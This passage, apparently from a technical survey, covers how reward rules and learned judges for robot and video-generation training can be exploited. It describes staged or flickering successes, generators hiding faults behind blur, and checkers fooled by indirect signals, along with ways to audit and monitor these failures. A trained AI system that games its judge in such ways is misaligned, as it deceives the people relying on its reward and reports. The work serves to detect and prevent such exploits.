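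5. The system reports a process score, which is the share of available points that the agent earned, and a yes-or-no verdict on whether the user got what they wanted.

The process and outcome results differ when something outside the agent's control blocks it. An agent that finds the right product but meets a login page it can't pass may earn full marks for process and still fail on outcome. Separating the two helps with diagnosis, but using the process score as the only reward would be risky. An agent could earn full marks by reaching an obstacle and reporting it, so training might favour routes that lead to obstacles. This is an inference, since Rosset and colleagues compared their verifier with human labels on recorded runs.

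On two sets of recorded runs, the Universal Verifier wrongly accepted 1% and 8% of failures. An earlier judge from the WebVoyager benchmark, which puts the screenshots into a single prompt, accepted 45% and 60%. When it used the same underlying model as the Universal Verifier, it still accepted 10% and 28%, so the stepwise design seems to account for part of the improvement. Human annotators missed things too, and after reading the verifier's reasoning they changed about 17% of their outcome verdicts, nearly all from success to failure.

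However, the Universal Verifier rejected nearly a third of real successes in both sets. If its errors were random, it would still give a stronger learning signal than the WebVoyager judge with the same model, since Gupta and Joshi's factor $J$ would be 0.67 and 0.61 on the two sets, compared with 0.46 and 0.54 for the WebVoyager judge.

The stepwise design also makes part of the consolidation rule visible again. A designer can inspect which screenshots the system kept and change $k$ or the points for each criterion. The selection has its own bias, because ties go to later screenshots and the system may discard weaker evidence from earlier in the run. The design also requires many model calls. A typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 calls, so judging as many episodes as Luo and colleagues used in one training run would take about 330,000.

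## Testing a rule before and during training

A designer can find many of a rule's loopholes before filming a robot or calling a judge. The designer only needs to write down the clip verdicts expected for an honest attempt and for several ways of cheating, then calculate the reward each rule would give.

### Six attempts on paper

Suppose the task is to leave a gear on its peg, and each attempt has ten clips. In the table below, "count" is the number of yeses and "entries" is the number of switches from no to yes.

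| Behaviour | Verdicts | Any clip | Last | First and last | Count | Entries | Three in a row | Last three | Should it earn the reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0000011111 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Flicker | 0001000100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Staged last clip | 0000000001 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Done then undone | 0011110000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
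| Repeated redoing | 0011001011 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Yes, but no more than honest work |
| Staged and held | 0000000111 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

The any-clip rule gives all six attempts the same reward, so it cannot teach the robot to prefer the honest one. The last-clip rule rejects flicker and the gear that came off, but it rewards both staged endings. Under a rule that counts yeses, an attempt in which the robot later knocked the gear off earns almost as much as honest work. Counting entries is worse, because flicker earns twice as much as honest work and repeated redoing earns three times as much.

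A rule that requires three yeses in a row accepts the episode in which the gear came off, because the three yeses can come before that happens. Requiring a yes in each of the last three clips avoids this, but it also rejects the episode with repeated redoing, even though the gear has been on its peg for the last two clips. A designer who wants to discourage redoing may find that acceptable.

The last column depends on the task. If the robot only had to keep a ball balanced for four clips at some point in the episode, 0011110000 is a success, and all three rules that check the ending wrongly reject it.

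The staged-and-held ending passes every success check in the table, and no formula that receives only the verdicts can distinguish it from a real success. A robot that worked slowly but actually fitted the gear in the eighth clip would produce the same verdicts, 0000000111, and so receive the same reward. Telling the two apart requires a better judge or a better view of the peg.

All six sequences start with a no, so the last-clip and first-and-last columns are identical. Adding 1111111111, for a gear that was already on its peg, shows the difference between the two rules, because the last-clip rule gives a reward of 1 and the first-and-last rule gives 0. The count gives this idle robot 10, twice as much as the honest one.

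A short program can test a rule on every possible sequence of verdicts, since ten yes-or-no verdicts can form only 1,024 sequences, and list each case where the rule disagrees with what the task requires. If the task requires a yes in the last clip, the any-clip rule wrongly accepts 511 sequences. A rule requiring three yes verdicts in a row wrongly accepts 238 and wrongly rejects 230, while a rule requiring a yes in each of the last three clips wrongly accepts none and wrongly rejects 384. The list shows which behaviour each rule would reward, but the counts are not error rates, because no policy produces all sequences equally often.

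### SimAudit

The paper test assumes that the designer knows which verdicts a behaviour will produce. To find out, the designer has to create the behaviour and run the real checker on it. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automated this in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* for three simulated robot benchmarks: RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo. Instead of a video judge, these benchmarks use hand-written programs that check for success by reading quantities such as object positions from the simulator. But an episode still counts as a success as soon as its checker reports success, which is the any-clip rule applied to single moments.

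Their system, SimAudit, works in four stages:

1. **Read.** A language-model agent receives the task instruction and the checker's code. It writes down what the instruction requires, using the instruction alone, and then what the checker accepts, using the code alone.
2. **Guess.** The agent proposes up to four situations in which the two descriptions disagree, and predicts the checker's verdict in each. One checker was supposed to confirm that an object was on a stand, but it tested only the object's horizontal position and whether the robot had commanded its grippers to open. The agent guessed that an object held above the stand would pass.
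3. **Stage.** The agent writes a short program that creates the situation in the unmodified simulator, using the robot's own movements where possible. In the stand task, the checker reported success while a computer mouse was still in the gripper, 21 cm above the stand.
4. **Review.** A separate vision-language model looks at images from several cameras, together with the instruction and the verdict. It never sees the code. It discards cases where the verdict was reasonable and cases that could not really occur, such as an object floating without support.

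Across 142 tasks, the agent proposed 568 situations, and the checker gave the predicted verdict in 183. After review and removal of duplicates, 61 defects remained in 49 tasks. The checker accepted a failure in 40 of them and rejected a success in 21. Two human annotators confirmed all 61 and found no defects in a random sample of 50 that the reviewer had rejected. On average, auditing a task cost $0.78 and took 18 minutes. The total is probably an undercount, because the agent reached its limit of four situations on every task.

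Only three of the 61 defects were cases of transient success. In one, a robot stacked three blocks with an overhang, and the checker accepted the stack, which was falling within 60 milliseconds. The most common defects were missing conditions (17), reliance on an indirect signal such as the gripper command (16), and requirements that the instruction never mentioned (15).

The researchers then repaired the checkers. They replaced indirect signals with physical measurements, matched the conditions to the instruction, and counted a success only after the conditions had held for one second. The repaired checkers still accepted 1,233 episodes by the benchmarks' scripted experts, so the tasks were still possible to pass. The new hold rule rejects the falling stack, but because it can be met at any point in the episode, it would accept a stack that the robot knocked over two seconds later.

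Re-scoring episodes from released policies changed the verdict on up to 9.1% of a policy's episodes. That maximum comes from a policy called VPP on RoboDojo, where ten of 110 episodes changed, all from failure to success. On RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboCasa365, the repairs mostly removed successes. The sharpest fall was in RoboTwin's bell-pressing task, where the success rate of a policy called X-VLA dropped from 95% to 20%. Its gripper had often stopped above the bell without touching it, and the simulator had reported contact across a gap of up to 2 cm. This fall had nothing to do with whether success lasted. Because the team applied all the repairs together, neither the 9.1% nor the drop in X-VLA's success rate measures the effect of requiring success to last.

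A breakdown in the appendix comes closer, because it attributes each changed verdict on RoboTwin 2.0 to a repair. Across five policies, the repaired checkers overturned 175 successes. Of these, 92 involved pressing without contact and 50 (29%) involved success that did not last. In one example, a phone tipped over within a second of being placed on its stand. SimAudit had found only one transient-success defect in that benchmark, so its defect count was a poor guide to how often policies would run into the problem. Song and colleagues did not train any policy against the original checkers. Such training might have made these cases more common.

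They also examined ten RoboTwin defects in which the checker reported success while the gripper was still holding the object. When they continued the simulation with the gripper commanded to open, the object ended up in the right place every time. A policy that was about to let go therefore looked the same in the recorded episode as one that would never have let go, and only footage from after the first success could show the difference.

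The same procedure should work for a video judge, but an agent can't read a neural network's loopholes from its code. It would have to guess them from the judge's prompt, the way frames are sampled and the consolidation rule. The simulator would still supply the true outcome.

### Collecting bad examples

A set of known exploits can be used to test each new version of a judge or rule. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, assembled one for systems that generate robot videos. The policy being trained is the video generator itself, so it can cheat by drawing a convincing picture. After training generators against two general-purpose video reward models, they found four recurring tricks among the highly scored videos: hiding faults behind blur or shadow, hardly moving, simplifying the background, and breaking the laws of physics while appearing to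 follow the prompt.

The test set has 180 videos, of which 100 are ordinary and 80 are hacking and control clips. The 80 include 57 failures, 3 clips in which the essential part can't be seen, and 20 that show real progress. Without those 20, a judge that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

Both general-purpose reward models gave a positive reward to all 60 clips that deserved none. This sounds worse than it is. Models that produce graded scores rarely output exactly zero, and GRPO responds to differences between scores, so a small positive reward for a failure does no harm if successes score higher. The results for the team's own judge are more instructive. It gives separate scores for task completion ($T$), physical plausibility ($P$) and visual quality ($V$), and combines them as

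$$R = (0.70\,T + 0.20\,P + 0.10\,V)(0.5 + 0.5\,P).$$

A clear, plausible video of a complete failure has $T = 0$ and $P = V = 1$, so it earns 0.30. Partial completion, with $T = 0.45$, earns about 0.62. A generator could therefore get nearly half the reward for partial success with a tidy video of a failed task. The researchers added a gate that sets the reward to zero when the evidence shows a failure or when something essential is hidden. The gate cut the number of wrongly rewarded clips from 48 of 60 to none with one underlying model, and from 51 to three with another. It did not make the judge reject more of the clips with real progress.

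These results show that the gate stops exploits Li and colleagues already knew about. They had used the same 180 videos to revise the judge through 16 versions, and an automatic system rather than people supplied the reference labels. They acknowledge both limits. A designer can avoid the first limit by setting aside some of the exploits until the judge and rule are final.

Real robot failures are harder to obtain because laboratories tend to discard them. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that this shortage makes reward models' scores too high. They tested three models on videos from RoboArena, a project in which several policies attempt the same task and a person scores each attempt from 0 to 100. ReWind learned from demonstrations and altered copies of them. GVL prompts GPT-5 to estimate progress frame by frame, and Dopamine is a vision-language model fine-tuned to predict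 rewards.

The researchers added up the model's rewards over each attempt and checked how often the attempt people preferred had the higher total. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The model's accuracy was 72% to 77% for picking up and placing objects, in the low to mid 60s for reorienting objects and pouring, and 52% to 62% for using tools. In one pouring video, nuts fell outside the plate while the scores from ReWind and GVL kept rising.

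Some of these errors may come from adding up the scores rather than from the models, since a sum can rank an attempt that hovers for a long time above one that succeeds late. The paper doesn't try any other rule. Ranking the same attempts by their final score, their highest score and their total would show how much of the disagreement each rule causes, without new calls to the models.

A common alternative, value-order correlation, checks only whether a model's scores rise during an expert's video. A program that ignored the images and returned the frame number would get a perfect result. Tian and colleagues point out that the measure also does not detect damage along the way, such as a robot knocking over a bowl as it moves towards its goal.

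They then added examples of failure to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions made little difference, but videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. Adding a score for each moment of the failed attempt brought an improvement of about 10% on pouring and tool use. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the benefit may be smaller on new tasks. Similarly, when Schroeder and colleagues trained a version of SOLE-R1 on expert attempts alone, policies exploited its rewards substantially more often.

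Some bad examples are easy to make by altering matching pairs of recordings and instructions. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), Huang, Liu and colleagues reversed the recording, negated the instruction, joined two tasks and swapped their order in only the recording or only the instruction, or joined two instructions and kept the recording of only one. Every altered pair was a failure, but the judges still gave them high scores. Those judges were built on CLIP and X-CLIP, image and video models from 2021 and 2022, and newer judges may do better. The test is still useful because it targets mistakes about order and completion that tuning a judge only on demonstrations, as Demo2Reward does, would not reveal.

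### Logging several rules at once

No test set can contain every behaviour that training will produce, so the designer also has to watch the policy as it learns. If the system already scores every clip, computing other rules from the same verdicts takes almost no extra work. One useful number is the share of recent episodes that contain a yes but end with a no:

$$G = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{e=1}^{M}\Big(\max_i z_{e,i} - z_{e,N}\Big).$$

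Here $z_{e,i}$ is the verdict on clip $i$ of episode $e$, and $M$ is the number of episodes. If $G$ rises during training, the policy may be learning to reach success without keeping it. The number of entries per episode is worth logging too, since a rise could mean the policy is undoing and redoing its work.

$G$ is useful only if episodes continue after the first success. If they stop there, the any-clip and last-clip rules always agree, so $G$ is zero whatever the policy has learned. Judging errors alone can also make $G$ large. With independent errors on 2% of clips and 50 clips per episode, $G$ would be about 62% for a policy that never succeeds. The change in $G$ since the start of training is therefore more informative than its level, and in a simulator it is better to calculate $G$ from the true state.

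A rule's score can differ from the real outcome even for policies that have not been trained against the rule. *MolmoSpaces* (2026), a set of simulated robot environments, compared episodes that stopped at the first success with episodes that ran for a fixed time, and found that policies sometimes succeeded and then undid the result. In successful episodes, the policy π0.5 switched between holding and not holding an object an average of 2.65 times before it reached the success threshold, and the older π0 did so 4.63 times. Frequent regrasping can therefore be ordinary clumsiness, so a designer needs to measure it before training to recognise an increase.

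Some researchers already plot both measures. *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution* (2026), which trains robots to correct grasping and planning errors separately, tracks success at any time and success at the end for four learning methods. Some of the baselines occasionally reached success but failed to keep it, which readers could not have seen from the any-time curve alone. Joshi and colleagues avoid separate test runs by measuring success in the training episodes, averaged over the last five epochs. But they count success at any point, so they could not use their log to detect policies that succeed and then fail.

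Fan and colleagues report a different pair of measures for CaPtain, their language model that controls a robot by writing code. On the same episodes, they record whether the final scene is correct, and whether the model has also declared that it is finished when the scene is correct. They add the second measure because a robot that doesn't declare completion can't be deployed. A designer could log both during training. If the first held steady while the second fell, the model would still be completing tasks but declaring them finished less often.

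CaPtain's reward should discourage such a drift. A correct declaration earns 1, a correct scene without one earns 0.25, and a false declaration costs 0.3. If $q$ is the probability that the scene is correct, and the small penalties for extra steps are left out, declaring is better than staying silent when

$$q - 0.3(1 - q) > 0.25\,q,$$

which holds whenever $q$ is above about 29%. A model that stopped declaring correct scenes would usually be giving up reward, so the fall would look more like a failure of learning than an exploit. A designer who logged only the final scene would miss it.

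### Checking rewarded episodes against the truth

Comparing rules can't reveal a mistake that affects all of them. If a robot opens the wrong drawer and the judge marks every clip from then on as a success, the any-clip, last-clip and last-three rules all give full reward and $G$ stays at zero. Finding such errors requires an independent measure of success.

Schroeder and colleagues plot perceived success against true success. Perceived success is the highest progress the judge predicted in an episode, averaged over episodes, and true success is the highest simulator reward, averaged in the same way. They call a failure reward hacking when perceived success is high and true success is low. When both are low, the judge's reward was probably too flat or noisy to learn from. SOLE-R1's failures were more often of this second kind, unlike those of GPT-5 and Gemini. Because both measures use the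 highest value in the episode, a policy that briefly succeeds and then drops the object can score high on both.

On a real robot, the independent measure is usually a person watching videos, and this reviewer is much more likely to see a loophole in rewarded episodes than in random ones. In the earlier example, the policy produced 1,000 episodes, of which the rule rewarded 40 real successes and 10 loopholes. A reviewer who watches 15 random episodes has a 14% chance of seeing a loophole, compared with 98% for 15 rewarded episodes. If the rewards are graded, the reviewer should watch the highest-scoring episodes first, because training pushes the policy towards them.

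If a reviewer finds no false positives in $n$ randomly chosen rewarded episodes, then with 95% confidence, false positives make up less than roughly $3/n$ of all rewarded episodes. For $n = 60$, that limit is about 5%. The limit applies only to the policy that produced those episodes, so the review has to be repeated as training changes the policy. The reviewer also needs to check a few rejected episodes to find out whether the rule is too strict.

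### A run without reward hacking

Monitoring doesn't always find an exploit. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) trained policies in a simulated house and on an emulated Android phone, using CLIP, a far weaker judge than today's. At each step, CLIP compared the current image with descriptions of the goal and of other goals. The reward followed the any-clip rule, so the episode ended with a reward of 1 once the probability of the right goal exceeded a threshold.

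The researchers recorded the true reward throughout training but never trained on it. It rose along with CLIP's reward. There was a systematic gap between the two, as expected from an imperfect judge, but the researchers saw no reward hacking "within the training budget". Larger versions of CLIP, which were more accurate on recordings, also produced better policies. An any-clip reward from a fallible judge can evidently teach useful behaviour.

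The finding is narrow, partly because Baumli and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the true reward while the judge's reward keeps rising. The drawer experiments by Luo and colleagues would not count under this definition, because true success rose along with openings of the wrong drawer. Baumli and colleagues' tasks also offered little room for flicker. Opening an app or finding an object is complete once it happens, and the episode ended before the result could be lost. A lifted object can be dropped, but the experiment gave the policy no reason to keep holding it.

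Longer training might also have changed the outcome. Schroeder and colleagues later saw frequent reward hacking with much stronger judges, so a weak judge is not what makes hacking likely. The reason may be that GPT-5 and Gemini gave graded rewards for progress, which a policy can raise a little at a time, whereas CLIP's reward was all or nothing. Nobody has tested this by changing only the form of the reward.

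### Which mistakes cost more

Tightening a rule usually trades false positives for false negatives, which are real successes that go unrewarded. Huang and colleagues tested which does more harm by replacing the judge with an artificial one whose errors they controlled. In one version, some subgoals earned no reward. In the other, every subgoal earned its reward, but the agent could also collect a one-off reward of 0.1 at certain wrong places. The false positives reduced final performance more.

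Their experiments with real judges suggest why. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the agent must fetch a key and escape a room, the judge gave rewards even for falling off a cliff. Such rewards repeatedly led agents into useless behaviour. Across three game environments, agents that learned from the judges' rewards scored 41% to 49% below agents rewarded only for exploring something new.

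The controlled test doesn't show exactly how large the difference is. At the same error percentage, one version removed that share of the subgoals while the other placed false rewards on that share of the whole map, which is probably many more places. Huang and colleagues also warn that their choice of tasks with extremely rare rewards may exaggerate the harm from false positives.

Under Gupta and Joshi's factor $J$, by contrast, an extra percentage point of either kind of error weakens the learning signal by the same amount. The two results are compatible because $J$ describes random errors, whereas Huang and colleagues' false rewards stayed in fixed places that an agent could learn to go to.

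The choice can depend heavily on this difference. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed. A lenient rule accepts 90% of successes and 2% of failures, while a strict one accepts 50% of successes and 0.2% of failures.

| | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Learning signal if errors are random ($J$) | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Share of rewarded episodes that really succeeded | 31% | 72% |

If the errors are random, the policy should learn faster under the lenient rule. If the policy can learn to cause the errors, more than two-thirds of the episodes that the lenient rule rewards are examples of errors it can exploit. The strict rule rewards fewer such episodes, but it gives the policy little to learn from at first because only about seven episodes in 1,000 earn any reward.

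Huang and colleagues' remedy is stricter than earlier methods, which kept giving rewards whenever the judge's score passed a threshold, up to a cap. It sets a high threshold from known successes and gives one reward per instruction, which amounts to a strict any-clip rule. In *Minigrid*, a simple navigation game, this raised the score from 12.4 to 31.2 with one judge and from 19.4 to 29.7 with another. It made little difference in the other two games. Because the remedy changed the threshold and ended repeated rewards at the same time, it is unclear how much of the gain came from fewer false positives and how much from rewarding each of them only once.
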